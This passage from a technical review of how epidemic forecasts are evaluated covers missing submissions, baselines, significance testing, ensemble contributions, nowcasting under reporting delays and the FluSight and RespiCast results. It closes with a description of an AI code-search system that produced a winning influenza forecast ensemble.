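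A more serious problem arises if teams choose which weeks to forecast. Suppose a model has a WIS of 8 when admissions are steady and 12 when they are about to turn, while the baseline scores 10 in both cases. If the two situations are equally common, the model is no better than the baseline on average. But if its team can tell in advance which weeks will be steady, and submits only then, the model gets a relative WIS of 0.80. Comparing it with other models can correct this only if they also do better in steady weeks.

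Teams can miss difficult periods without intending to. In Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, the model LNQ-ens1 beat all others on most measures. It submitted forecasts for about two-thirds of the study period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave and the start of Omicron, when forecasts were at their worst, so we can't tell from its shared forecasts how it would have done in either wave.

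Evaluators usually set a minimum number of forecasts to limit these problems. Lopez and colleagues required forecasts for half of the weeks, Cramer and colleagues 60%, and Mathis and colleagues 75% of all requested forecasts. Cramer and colleagues found that changing their threshold hardly affected the rankings. But a threshold can exclude the model a health agency would most like to know about. Mathis and colleagues dropped 12 models from the main analysis of 2022–23. One of them, LUcompUncertLab-humanjudgment, was the only model whose 95% intervals covered more than 80% of outcomes from October to January, when admissions rose steeply and peaked.

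### Filling the gaps or modelling the difficulty

The simplest alternative is to score only the forecasts that every model made. *Deep COVID-19 Forecasting for Multiple States with Data Augmentation* (2023) does this for models that submitted at least 90% of the forecasts. The comparison is easy to understand, but it wastes data. If 20 models each miss 5% of forecasts independently, only 36% of the forecasts remain. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, offers such a common set in its influenza scoring report from early 2026. It had to leave out one model, PyRenew, which covered too few horizons.

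Another option is imputation, which means filling in a score for each missing forecast. In the four-week example the choice of filling matters a great deal:

| Method | Model A | Model B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of submitted forecasts | 20 | 9 | 25 |
| Shared weeks only | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Missing scores set to the worst that week | 20 | 24.5 | 25 |
| Missing scores set to the others' average | 20 | 22.5 | 25 |

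Giving a missing forecast the worst score discourages teams from skipping difficult weeks, but it also penalizes a team whose server failed. Unlike relative WIS, this method treats reliability as part of a model's quality, which may suit an agency that needs a forecast every Wednesday. Giving a missing forecast the average of the other models' scores is more lenient, but a team with a poor model could then improve its ranking by not submitting forecasts.

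Regression adjustment estimates how difficult each forecast was. A regression of the logarithm of the score on the model and the week would estimate B's scores at 90% of the baseline's and predict a score of 36 for each missing week. Lopez and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the WIS separately for each team on the forecast horizon, the number of reported cases and the phase of the epidemic (rising, peak, falling or trough). They could then compare teams at the same case count even though the teams had covered different weeks.

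This uses more information than imputation, but it relies on the regression being right. For LNQ-ens1, the estimate for rising phases comes entirely from waves before June 2021, and the regression does not account for a new variant. The logarithm of the WIS, like that of the CRPS, also somewhat favors overconfident models.

Cramer and colleagues also ranked the models separately for each forecast target. If n models forecast it and a model comes r-th, its standardised rank is

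1 − (r − 1)/(n − 1),

so the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Large states can't dominate an average of ranks. On the other hand, ranks ignore the size of the errors, so a narrow defeat costs as much as a disastrous one if no other model comes in between.

### The choice of baseline

A relative WIS below 1 means more when the baseline is good. The COVID-19 and influenza hubs in the United States use the last reported count as the baseline's median forecast for each of the next four weeks, and base the width of its intervals on past week-to-week changes. This baseline is easy to compute and works for a new disease, but its median forecast never rises or falls. In Cramer and colleagues' data, its average WIS increased from 35.8 at one week ahead to 70.1 at four weeks. Eleven models beat it at one week and 19 at four, even though every model was less accurate at four weeks.

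The baseline is also vulnerable to reporting errors. If a state adds a backlog of old deaths to one week's count, the baseline forecasts the inflated number for each of the next four weeks, and any team that smooths its data will look skilful by comparison.

A seasonal average uses the usual level for the time of year. It is a better test at long horizons, where last week's count is of little use, but it needs years of comparable data and fails in an unusual season. Delphi scores both kinds of baseline alongside the influenza models. A simple autoregression can continue a recent trend and is usually harder to beat. In *EpiFlow*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) used an ARIMA baseline to test whether measurements of virus in wastewater improve forecasts of COVID-19 admissions in Virginia. This was a sensible choice because the ARIMA model used the same admissions data without the wastewater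 measurements, whereas a model could beat last week's count even if the wastewater measurements didn't help.

Changing the reference model divides every relative WIS by the same number, so the ranking stays the same, but the number of models that appear useful can change sharply. In the 2021–22 influenza season, six models beat the last-value baseline. The best was CMU-TimeSeries, a basic quantile autoregression, with a relative WIS of 0.74. If it had been the reference, no other model would have scored below 1, and the hub's ensemble would have gone from 0.82 to 1.11. In 2022–23, 12 models beat the usual baseline, but only one would have beaten CMU-TimeSeries.

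This is a harsh standard, since nobody knew before the first season that CMU-TimeSeries would do so well. But a hub that reports only the last-value comparison makes most entrants look better than they would against a competent simple model. Including several baselines takes little extra work. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* included three of varying complexity.

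### How many independent tests are there?

Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million forecasts, but these came from only 73 weeks of one pandemic. When a new variant arrives, cases rise in most states at once, and a model that fails to predict the rise in one state will miss it in nearly all of them.

By a rough calculation, if the difference between two models' scores has a correlation of 0.3 between any two states, 50 states provide about as much information as three independent ones. Adding thousands of counties with the same correlation would hardly help. If the correlation between neighbouring weeks is 0.5 and halves with each further week, 73 weeks provide about as much information as 25 independent ones. The 3,650 forecasts for 50 states over 73 weeks at one horizon would then be worth about 80 independent tests.

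The Diebold–Mariano test takes the dependence between weeks into account. Let dₜ be the difference between two models' scores in week t, and d̄ its average over T weeks. For forecasts h weeks ahead, the test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √([γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ_(h−1))] / T),

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is their covariance k weeks apart. Values beyond about ±2 are evidence of a real difference. The sum stops at h − 1 because forecasts made at least h weeks apart do not overlap.

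Suppose one model's weighted interval score (WIS) is 3 points lower on average than another's across 20 weekly forecasts made four weeks ahead, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6. If the weeks were independent, the Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic would be 2.2, with a p-value of 0.03. If differences one, two and three weeks apart have correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the statistic falls to 1.2 and the p-value rises to 0.23. The evaluator can account for dependence between states by averaging the differences over all states before the test, which leaves one value per week.

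The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano introduced the test in 1995. They used it to check whether the market's forward rate predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the Dutch guilder better than a forecast of no change, a baseline similar to those used in forecast hubs. They found no significant difference. The test is difficult to apply to epidemics mainly because it relies on large-sample theory, and a season supplies perhaps 30 weeks of data and a single peak.

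A block bootstrap needs fewer formulas. The evaluator draws blocks of consecutive weeks at random, with replacement, until the new series is as long as the original, keeping all the places in a week together. They then recompute every model's relative WIS, and repeat the whole procedure a thousand times or more. The spread of the results gives an interval for each model's relative WIS, and the evaluator can also count how often each model comes first. Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason used block bootstraps in 2011 to find which forecasts of American inflation were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. The same approach would suit a hub, because reporting a group of models that may each be the best is often more honest than reporting a numbered list.

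The blocks need to be long enough to preserve the dependence, but eight-week blocks divide 73 weeks into only about nine pieces. Resampling also cannot show how the models would have performed in a kind of wave that never occurred.

Relative WIS by itself allows no formal tests, so Lopez and colleagues used generalised estimating equations, a form of regression for grouped data. Its standard errors can allow for correlation within each group, here a state. At the average case count, six team models and the hub's ensemble had a lower expected WIS than the baseline, and eight models had a higher one. But the method assumes that states are independent, and Lopez and colleagues found that neighbouring states had similar relative scores. The ensemble's scores had a Moran's I of 0.36, where a value close to 0 means no spatial correlation. The confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

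Making many comparisons also produces some false positives. With 28 models there are 378 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about 19 pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. Testing against only one or two reference forecasts reduces the problem. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, which compares ways of combining forecasts, marks the methods that score significantly better than the plain mean or median of the forecasts.

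### What a model adds to an ensemble

Health agencies often publish only the ensemble, so a hub may care less about a model's own accuracy than about whether including it improves the combined forecast. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) proposes two measures of this contribution. The first removes one model and records how much worse the ensemble becomes. The second repeats this for every possible subset of the other models and averages the results, adapting the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

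Suppose three models predict 80, 85 and 130 patients, and 100 arrive. The ensemble forecast is the mean of the three predictions, 98.3, which is off by 1.7. Without the third model it would be 82.5, which is off by 17.5, so the third model's contribution is the difference between the two errors, 15.8.

| Forecast | Own error | Contribution to the full ensemble | Average over all subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
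| 80 | 20 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| 85 | 15 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| 130 | 30 | 15.8 | 13.5 |

The least accurate model contributes most because it is the only one whose error offsets the errors of the others. In the last column, the two subsets with one other model each have a weight of ¼, and the subset with both other models has a weight of ½.

This happened in Massachusetts in the week ending 25 December 2021. For deaths forecast four weeks ahead, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had a WIS of 123.4, compared with 20.4 for Karlen-pypm. But it was the only one of nine models that predicted too many deaths, so it improved the ensemble more than any other. One week's result could easily be luck, and a model that always predicts too many deaths is useful only while the others predict too few.

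Over a longer period, more accurate models usually contributed more to the ensemble. Kim and colleagues compared ten models of COVID-19 deaths over 109 weeks and 50 states. The two most accurate models also contributed most, though in reverse order. Removing any one of five models would have slightly improved the full ensemble, but only two of those five had a negative contribution when averaged over all subsets, since it is harder for a model to add something new when the other nine are already included.

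These values depend on the ensemble as well as the model. Kim and colleagues averaged the forecasts, whereas the COVID-19 hub had used their median since July 2020. In the example with three forecasts, using the median would cut the third model's contribution from 15.8 to 2.5. Computing time also limits the second measure, because the number of subsets doubles with each added model.

The handling of missing forecasts can also change how models rank. *modelimportance* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can omit a missing contribution, or replace it with the worst or the average contribution of the other models. The demonstration uses three models and four influenza forecasts, with one of PSI-DICE's forecasts deliberately deleted. If the missing value is omitted, PSI-DICE has the highest average contribution, 37.2, ahead of the baseline's 28.4. Replacing the missing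 value with the average puts PSI-DICE just behind the baseline, at 27.9, and replacing it with the worst value lowers PSI-DICE to −17.6.

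## Scoring forecasts against counts that are later revised

Every score so far compares a forecast with an observed count, but health authorities revise their counts, usually upwards, as late reports arrive. Forecasters have to allow for the missing reports, and evaluators have to decide which version of the count to score against.

### The reporting triangle

A reporting triangle lists events by the week they happened and how long the reports took to arrive. In this hypothetical example, an authority publishes hospital admissions every week, and all reports arrive within two weeks of the first release.

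| Week of admission | In first release | One week later | Two weeks later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 32 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 68 | 31 | 11 | 110 |
| 3 | 72 | 36 | 12 | 120 |
| 4 | 80 | 37 | – | 117 |
| 5 | 84 | – | – | 84 |

The totals suggest that admissions peaked in week 3 and have since dropped by 30%, but weeks 4 and 5 are incomplete. Of the 330 admissions in the three complete weeks, hospitals reported 198 (60%) in time for the first release, 99 (30%) a week later and 33 (10%) two weeks later. If these shares still hold, the authority knows of 90% of the admissions in week 4 and 60% of those in week 5. Scaling up gives

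117 / 0.90 = 130 and 84 / 0.60 = 140,

so admissions have probably risen by about 10 every week. An estimate of this kind is a nowcast.

The chain ladder method also uses the partly complete weeks. It comes from insurance, where it estimates how many claims customers have yet to report (*Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*, 2025). The method fills in the triangle one column at a time. In weeks 1 to 4, hospitals sent 278 reports on time and 136 one week late. Week 5 has 84 on-time reports, so we can expect 84 × 136/278 ≈ 41 more next week. In weeks 1 to 3, 33 reports came two weeks late and 297 came earlier, which adds (84 + 41) × 33/297 ≈ 14. The nowcast is 84 + 41 + 14 = 139.

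Both calculations assume that delays have not changed. Suppose hospitals are short of staff in week 5 and report only half of their 140 admissions on time. The authority divides the 70 reported admissions by 0.60 and gets 117, so the nowcast shows a fall while admissions are still rising. If a new computer system instead raises the on-time share to 70%, the nowcast is 163. Slow reporting is the more worrying case. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) notes that delays tend to lengthen when caseloads are high, so a nowcast may be too low when hospitals are under most strain.

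Delays also differ between groups of patients. In the German COVID-19 data that Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, the average delay was 3.7 days for children under five and 5.9 days for people aged 35 to 59. When they used delay and uncertainty estimates from the whole population for each age group, the WIS rose by 14% overall and more than doubled for the youngest children, mostly because those nowcasts were too high. Doubling the amount of past data cut the WIS by 6%, and halving it raised the WIS by 8%.

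### Nowcasts with uncertainty

Johnson and colleagues put an interval around a nowcast by repeating the calculation for earlier dates, using only the reports available then, and comparing the results with the reports that arrived later. They use these errors to estimate the spread of a negative binomial distribution, which resembles a Poisson distribution but allows more scatter. They apply this distribution only to the missing reports and then add the reports already received, so the nowcast for week 5 could not fall below 84.

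Other models describe the epidemic and the reporting system together. If λ_t is the expected number of admissions on day t, and p_d is the probability that a report takes d days, then the expected number of admissions from day t that hospitals report after d days is

λ_t × p_d.

Modellers typically assume that λ_t changes gradually and often let p_d vary with the day of the week, then estimate both from the triangle. Assuming gradual change makes the nowcast more stable when there are few recent reports, but it can hide a sudden change in trend.

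Wolffram and colleagues tested eight nowcasting models in real time between 22 November 2021 and 29 April 2022, following a preregistered evaluation plan. The target was Germany's official COVID-19 hospitalisation rate, which counted patients by the date a health authority registered their positive test. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* points out that this definition adds the time between registration and admission to the ordinary reporting delay. Same-day figures contained only 50% to 60% of the eventual total. Figures contained about 85% after two weeks, and corrections of more than 3% were still to come after 70 days.

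The models removed much of the resulting bias, but most nowcasts were still slightly too low, and nearly all models' intervals were too narrow. Six of the eight models ignored delays longer than 35 to 42 days. The model with the best average score allowed for delays of up to 84 days, but it also used the number of confirmed cases, so its success can't be credited to the longer delays alone. For the most recent days, the average of all submitted nowcasts did best.

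### First report, fixed lag or final count

The ranking of two models can reverse depending on which version of the counts an evaluator treats as the truth. Suppose two models forecast admissions for week 6 of the example. Model A, fitted to first releases, predicts 95, and Model B, fitted to complete counts, predicts 145.

| Version of the week 6 count | Count | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|
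| First release | 90 | 5 | 55 |
| One week later | 135 | 40 | 10 |
| Two weeks later (final) | 150 | 55 | 5 |

Each model is accurate for the version of the count it was built to predict. A hub therefore has to announce which version it will score forecasts against before anyone submits one.

First reports are a reasonable target when a decision depends on them. In autumn 2021, Germany introduced thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 hospitalisations per 100,000 people for restrictions, and applied them to the rate as first published. But a first report also depends on how quickly an area reports. Same-day figures contained more than 75% of the final count in Bremen and less than 50% in Saxony. A first report of 3 would typically have meant a final rate below 4 in Bremen and above 6 in Saxony.

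The final count, if there is one, is closer to what happened. Wolffram and colleagues used the data as they stood on 8 August 2022, so counts for the first date in the study had about 260 days to be corrected and counts for the last had about 100. *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts* evaluates nowcasts from the same hub against the data of 8 February 2024. Scores from the two evaluations are therefore not strictly comparable, even though the nowcasts are the same.

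A fixed lag gives every date the same time for corrections. Johnson and colleagues use the count available 40 days later. *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations* (Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle, 2026) uses four weeks for hospitalisations with severe acute respiratory infections (SARI), where corrections are mostly negligible after three. A fixed lag is probably the best choice for routine comparisons, provided that few reports arrive after it. If many do, a fixed lag favours models that leave out long delays.

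Some targets never get a final count. In Switzerland, many records of COVID-19 hospitalisations lacked the date symptoms began. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* therefore compares its early estimates of hospitalisations by symptom date with later, more settled nowcasts. Agreement between the two shows that the estimates are stable, but both could share the same error.

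### Errors in the starting value

Scoring against final counts also penalizes a forecaster for reports that were missing when they made the forecast. In week 5 of the example, a forecaster sees 84 admissions, expects 20% growth and predicts 101 for week 6. The final counts are 140 for week 5 and 150 for week 6, so the forecast is 49 too low and the WIS records an underprediction. But growth was only 7%, and the same forecaster would have predicted 168 from the correct starting count, which is 18 too high. The score is correct for the published forecast, but it wrongly suggests that the forecaster underestimated growth.

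Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle measured how much the starting value matters. They ran three forecasting models on German SARI data from November 2023 to September 2024: a seasonal time-series model called hhh4 and two machine-learning models, LightGBM and TSMixer. First releases contained about 75% of the final count on average. Each model started from one of four versions of the recent data:

- the incomplete counts as published
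- the same counts without the latest week
- a nowcast, including its uncertainty
- the final counts, which nobody could have had at the time

Starting from the nowcast generally gave better forecasts than using the raw counts or dropping the latest week, especially at short horizons. Using the final counts was only slightly better overall than using the nowcast, and the two machine-learning models did slightly worse with the final counts at some horizons. The researchers suggest that the uncertainty in the nowcast widened these models' intervals, which improved their calibration. For this indicator, a simple nowcast recovered most of the accuracy lost to reporting delays. The result comes from a single season with fairly stable reporting, so it may not hold in a new outbreak.

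The baseline also needs to be corrected for expected revisions, or teams that start from a nowcast will beat it too easily. Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle therefore based their last-value baseline on the nowcast.

### Late uploads, holidays and new rules

A late bulk upload can distort later nowcasts even if every report ends up in the right week. Suppose one hospital misses the first release for week 3 and sends its 30 admissions two weeks late. The row for week 3 changes from 72, 36 and 12 to 42, 36 and 42. Its total is still 120, but the estimated share of on-time reports over the three complete weeks falls from 60% to 51%. The nowcast for week 5 therefore rises from 140 to 165, although the data for week 5 are unchanged.

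Some earlier forecast hubs avoided nowcasting by counting events by report date. An upload of old admissions then looks like a sudden wave, and Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle add that the method blurs recent trends.

Holidays cause similar problems on a predictable schedule. The German SARI system publishes nothing between Christmas and New Year, so all admissions from that period appear late. If a model treats these delays as normal, it will scale up the January figures too much. Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle remove weeks without a first release from the triangle before they estimate the delays.

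After a permanent change in reporting rules, a nowcast stays biased until enough data under the new rules have accumulated. If a new rule raises the on-time share from 60% to 80%, the first nowcast is a third too high. When five of the 15 weeks used to estimate the share follow the new rule, the estimated share is about 67% and the nowcast is still 20% too high. A shorter window adapts faster, but its estimates are noisier.

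Evaluators can reasonably exclude weeks when reporting broke down, but they should set the rule for exclusion before seeing any scores. Otherwise they may exclude weeks when a model failed for other reasons.

### Germany's 2024–25 respiratory season

The German researchers followed their retrospective test of SARI forecasts with a real-time one. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026, *PLOS Computational Biology*) reports the results. Eight models in total produced nowcasts and forecasts of the two main targets, SARI hospitalisations and visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections. The project also forecast confirmed cases of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), with one forecasting model for each. Authorities revised all four indicators after publication, so every forecast included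 a nowcasting step.

The nowcasts were accurate overall, but some were too high in early January because of the Christmas break. The forecasts were mostly well calibrated, and most models beat simple baselines. When the evaluation included separate forecasts for each age group, most of the differences from the last-value baseline were statistically significant. In the retrospective test a year earlier, few of the differences in the national totals were significant. But the age groups go through the same winter, so they are not independent tests.

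The forecasts were weakest around the peak. Many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early, for example in late January, although SARI hospitalisations peaked in mid-February. Some flatness is normal in weekly medians when the date of the peak is uncertain. Turning down too early is more serious, because a hospital relying on such a forecast might have reduced its staff several weeks too soon. In the previous season's retrospective test, the ensemble forecast also suggested that the peak was over, just before a second, higher one. Two seasons are too few to show whether the models generally turn down too early.

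### Scoring variants from a few sequenced samples

Nowcasts of virus variants are also hard to score because laboratories sequence only a small share of positive samples. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) describes a hub that collects teams' estimates of the share of infections each variant causes. The estimates cover each state and each day from 31 days before the nowcast date to 10 days after it. Nobody observes these shares directly. If a variant causes 30% of infections and a state sequences three samples, there is a 34% chance that none of them contains the variant. A correct forecast of 30% would then look badly wrong.

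The hub therefore waits 90 days, counts the sequenced samples, N, and simulates the counts each forecast implies for N samples. A team submits 100 possible sets of shares. For each set, the hub draws 100 sets of counts from a multinomial distribution with N samples, which gives 10,000 simulated results. It scores them with the energy score, which has the same formula as the CRPS but uses distances between whole lists of counts instead of single numbers. With only three samples, counts vary widely even if the forecast is perfect. The simulated counts include this variation, so it is not treated as the forecaster's error. The method assumes that laboratories choose samples more or less at random.

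Samples that are already public can also reward forecasters for reporting a share they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that a variant causes half of all infections, and a state has published two samples from Monday, both containing it. If the state later adds two more, the variant's expected final share of the samples is 75%, so the forecaster would score better by reporting 75% than 50%. The hub removes this incentive by scoring only days for which no samples were public at the time of the nowcast, which excludes 9.8% of the possible days. It also sorts all samples using the variant definitions in force on the nowcast date, because later definitions may split one variant into two.

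Between October 2024 and June 2025, MacArthur and colleagues compared five models with a baseline that pooled all American samples and made the same nowcast for every state. Outside California, no model beat the baseline on the Brier score. The best, UMass-HMLR, had a relative Brier score of 1.003 and a relative energy score of 0.99. Two models built only for California used larger and more timely local data and did slightly better than the baseline there, with relative Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.99. Pooling probably helped because data were sparse. California supplied 9,220 samples over the study, while Idaho, Maine and Nebraska supplied one each. The baseline has performed less well more recently.

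### Why retrospective tests flatter models

In a retrospective test, researchers run a model on past data as if the outcomes were still unknown. The most common flaw is using revised inputs. In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025), Alhassan, Karami and colleagues produced 133 weekly forecasts with each of 11 models, covering March 2022 to September 2024. They fitted each model only to the ten weeks before the forecast, but took all the values from a single data release of 26 October 2024, so the inputs already included any corrections made before that date. In the reporting triangle example, this would be like starting from 140 admissions when forecasters at the time saw 84. Models that rely heavily on the latest value gain most, so revised inputs can change the ranking as well as the scores.

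Adiga and colleagues simulated reporting delays when they tested wastewater data in Virginia, and the wastewater data still improved the forecasts. A simulated delay shows what happens when recent values are missing, but not what happens when the authority later corrects published values.

Tuning in hindsight is harder to detect. Suppose a team tries 16 equally good versions of a model on one past season, and their average scores differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 5%. If these chance differences are independent, the best version will look about 9% better than average, and that advantage will disappear the following season. Related versions tend to make the same errors, so the real effect is usually smaller. Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle took care to use only data available at the time, but they acknowledge that knowing something about the test season may still have influenced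 their models. Their ensemble had the best score at every forecast horizon in the retrospective test, but it was not consistently the best in real time the following season. Hindsight may partly explain the difference, and so may the change in season and in the set of models.

Pretrained models add a third problem, because their training data may overlap with the test period. If a time-series model was trained on a large collection of public data, that collection may include the final versions of the counts it is supposed to forecast. If a language model was trained on text up to summer 2025, that text may include news reports about when the 2024–25 influenza season peaked. Withholding the later counts from the model's input does not help, because information about them may already be in its parameters. Removing the test series from the training data may not be enough either, since a neighbouring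 country's data can reveal the timing of the same wave.

One check is to compare the pretrained model's lead over an ordinary model before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop in the lead suggests overlap, although the later season may have suited the ordinary model better.

Retrospective tests do not always exaggerate a model's advantage. *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026) compares a single model that forecasts total hospital admissions for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV with the sum of separate forecasts for each disease. The single model's advantage was more consistent in the real-time test than in the retrospective one. The two tests covered different periods, so this doesn't show that real-time conditions helped it.

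### Archived data and prospective submission

If an authority archives every data release, researchers can avoid the problem of revised inputs by rerunning a model on the figures that were available on a given date. ACCIDDA's tutorial *02.1 nowcasting demo* uses archived data from Delphi to make a nowcast of influenza admissions in Maryland for 10 February 2025, then checks it against the data of 21 March. These archives often cover only a short period. The public archive of German SARI data begins in September 2023, and researchers could use older reports to reconstruct only the national totals back to early 2023, so Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle could not test their system on more seasons.

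An archive does not prevent researchers from tuning a model to outcomes they already know or testing it on data it was trained on. For a pretrained model, they also have to restrict the test to outcomes after its training data end, and even then they can tune the rest of the system to those outcomes.

Prospective submission prevents all three problems because teams submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Registering the evaluation plan in advance also stops evaluators from choosing the truth data, the baseline or the excluded weeks after seeing the scores. But evidence accumulates slowly, at about one winter peak a year, and teams often change their models in the meantime.

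A prospective test also measures a whole working system, including its mistakes. Johnson and colleagues later found a programming error that had affected the width of the intervals from one of the eight models in the German COVID-19 nowcasting test. Their version of the method without the error had a 12% lower WIS for the national figures. This retrospective rerun is a better guide to the method itself than the original score, which shows how well the system worked in the winter of 2021–22.

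## What the large forecast comparisons have found

Forecast hubs provide the best evidence on how well epidemic models forecast, because they collect forecasts before the outcomes are known. The longest-running hub is FluSight, which CDC has run every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when little influenza circulated. In most hubs, the combined forecast has ranked at or near the top. Forecasts of every kind have done badly when an epidemic suddenly sped up or changed direction.

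### The record up to 2023

In FluSight's early seasons, teams forecast outpatient visits for influenza-like illness. *Carnegie Mellon's Flu Forecasts Prove Most Accurate* (Spice, 2017) reports that the university's Delphi group took first and second place among 28 systems in 2016–17. The university had also come first in the two previous seasons, and three wins in a row are unlikely to be luck.

COVID-19 was harder to forecast. Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams and found that the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the observed counts during the major growth phases. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, which gives forecasters some warning. Cramer and colleagues found that the US hub's ensemble produced the most consistently accurate forecasts of deaths.

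FluSight switched to forecasting hospital admissions in 2021–22. Mathis and colleagues ranked its ensemble second that season and fifth the next.

### Ten seasons of FluSight

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* covers six seasons of influenza-like illness, from 2014–15 to 2019–20, and four seasons of hospital admissions, from 2021–22 to 2024–25. CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. No single type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally beat mechanistic and machine-learning models at forecasting influenza-like illness, but they have not done so consistently for hospital admissions.

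The review also found that teams with more years in the competition tended to forecast more accurately, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. Teams may learn from experience, or those with poor results may drop out, which would produce the same correlation without any team improving. Following the same teams from year to year would help distinguish between these explanations.

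In 2023–24, 28 of the 36 submitted models met CDC's criteria for evaluation. Of these, only UMass-flusion beat the ensemble, and nine did worse than the baseline. The ensemble beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, and its relative WIS varied the least between them. This consistency is valuable to CDC, which has to publish a forecast for every state without knowing in advance where a given model will fail.

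The ensemble did less well on influenza the following winter. Delphi's *season summary 2025* reports an average WIS on raw counts of 128.6 for the model PSI-PROF, 139.7 for Delphi's own CMU-TimeSeries and 140.8 for the ensemble. The gap between the last two is not meaningful, because the standard deviation of individual scores often exceeded their mean, so a few very bad weeks could easily have decided the order. Most influenza models had 95% intervals that were too narrow. For COVID-19, the ensemble came first with 35.2, ahead of a simple autoregression, UMass-ar6_pooled, with 37.8.

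The ensemble's results since the switch to hospital admissions look like this:

| Season | Place of the FluSight ensemble | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 2nd | CMU-TimeSeries |
| 2023–24 | 2nd | UMass-flusion |
| 2024–25 | Behind at least two models on raw counts | PSI-PROF |
| 2025–26 | 7th of 39 | Google_SAI-FluEns |

The ensemble came fifth in 2022–23, the missing season. Its rankings are only roughly comparable between seasons, because the set of competitors and some of the scoring changed every year.

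### Europe

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control started its own hub, RespiCast, in 2023. Teams forecast the incidence of influenza-like illness and the broader category of acute respiratory infection one to four weeks ahead in 26 countries. Both measures come from primary care visits, so they include many illnesses that influenza did not cause.

*Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) covers the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. In most countries and forecasting rounds, the ensemble had a better WIS and a smaller absolute error than the last-value baseline and the individual models. Its intervals were fairly reliable but somewhat too narrow, especially in some countries. Its advantage shrank in some weeks, and the paper lists noisy data, reporting delays and fewer participating teams among the likely reasons. Losing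 two teams may weaken a small hub's ensemble, though it would have little effect on an American one with dozens of members.

By contrast, Schienle found that in Germany's own project, the ensemble was among the best forecasts during the same second winter but did not consistently outperform individual models.

### The 2025–26 season in the United States

Thirty-four teams submitted 53 models for influenza admissions between 22 November 2025 and 20 May 2026. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) includes the 39 that met its criteria, which included submitting at least 75% of the forecasts. The ensemble ranked seventh and was one of only 12 models that beat the baseline, which repeats last week's count, in every jurisdiction.

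The season was moderate, but admissions rose quickly, from mid-November to a peak of more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. CDC's forecast of 10 December correctly predicted an increase, but its range for the peak week ended at 26,800, so a hospital system that had prepared for the top of the range would have been short by a third. The ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals missed both the late-December rise and the mid-January fall.

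CDC also publishes an outlook for the whole respiratory season every August. For 2025–26, it expected the peak rate of hospitalisations for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) combined to be within 20% of the previous season's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports a peak of 16.6 hospitalisations per 100,000 people, 15% below the previous season's 19.5.

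The forecast for the total was about right, although CDC misjudged COVID-19. It had expected a peak similar to or higher than the previous winter's 4.2 per 100,000, but the actual peak was 2.0. This error had little effect on the total because influenza accounted for most of the admissions in the peak week. A simple baseline would also have predicted "about the same as last year", so the result is weak evidence of the experts' skill. CDC's scenario model overestimated the height of the COVID-19 peak but was more useful on timing, as its median date for the peak, 10 January, was only about a week late.

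### How Google built the winning entry

Google ranked first in CDC's evaluation. Shamsi (2026) announced the result in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* on the day the evaluation came out. Google's entry, Google_SAI-FluEns, is an ensemble of forecasting programs that an AI system wrote. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists it among the contributors to the FluSight forecasts.

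*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A large language model receives a description of the task, the data and the score, and writes a program that makes forecasts. ERA runs the program, scores its forecasts of past weeks, and prompts the language model to rewrite one of the programs written so far. ERA repeats this cycle, usually until the score stops improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

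The important choice is which program to rewrite next. Always taking the best one would soon get stuck on variations of a single idea. ERA instead picks the program with the highest value of

rank score + (1/n) × √(V₁ + … + Vₙ) / (1 + V),

where n is the number of programs so far and the rank score runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best. V starts at 1 for each program and goes up by one whenever the search adds a descendant of it. Suppose there are 100 programs and their V values add up to 400. A program with no descendants gets a bonus of 0.10, and one with 18 descendants gets 0.01. The unexplored program can therefore be chosen ahead of a heavily explored one that ranks up to about eight places higher.

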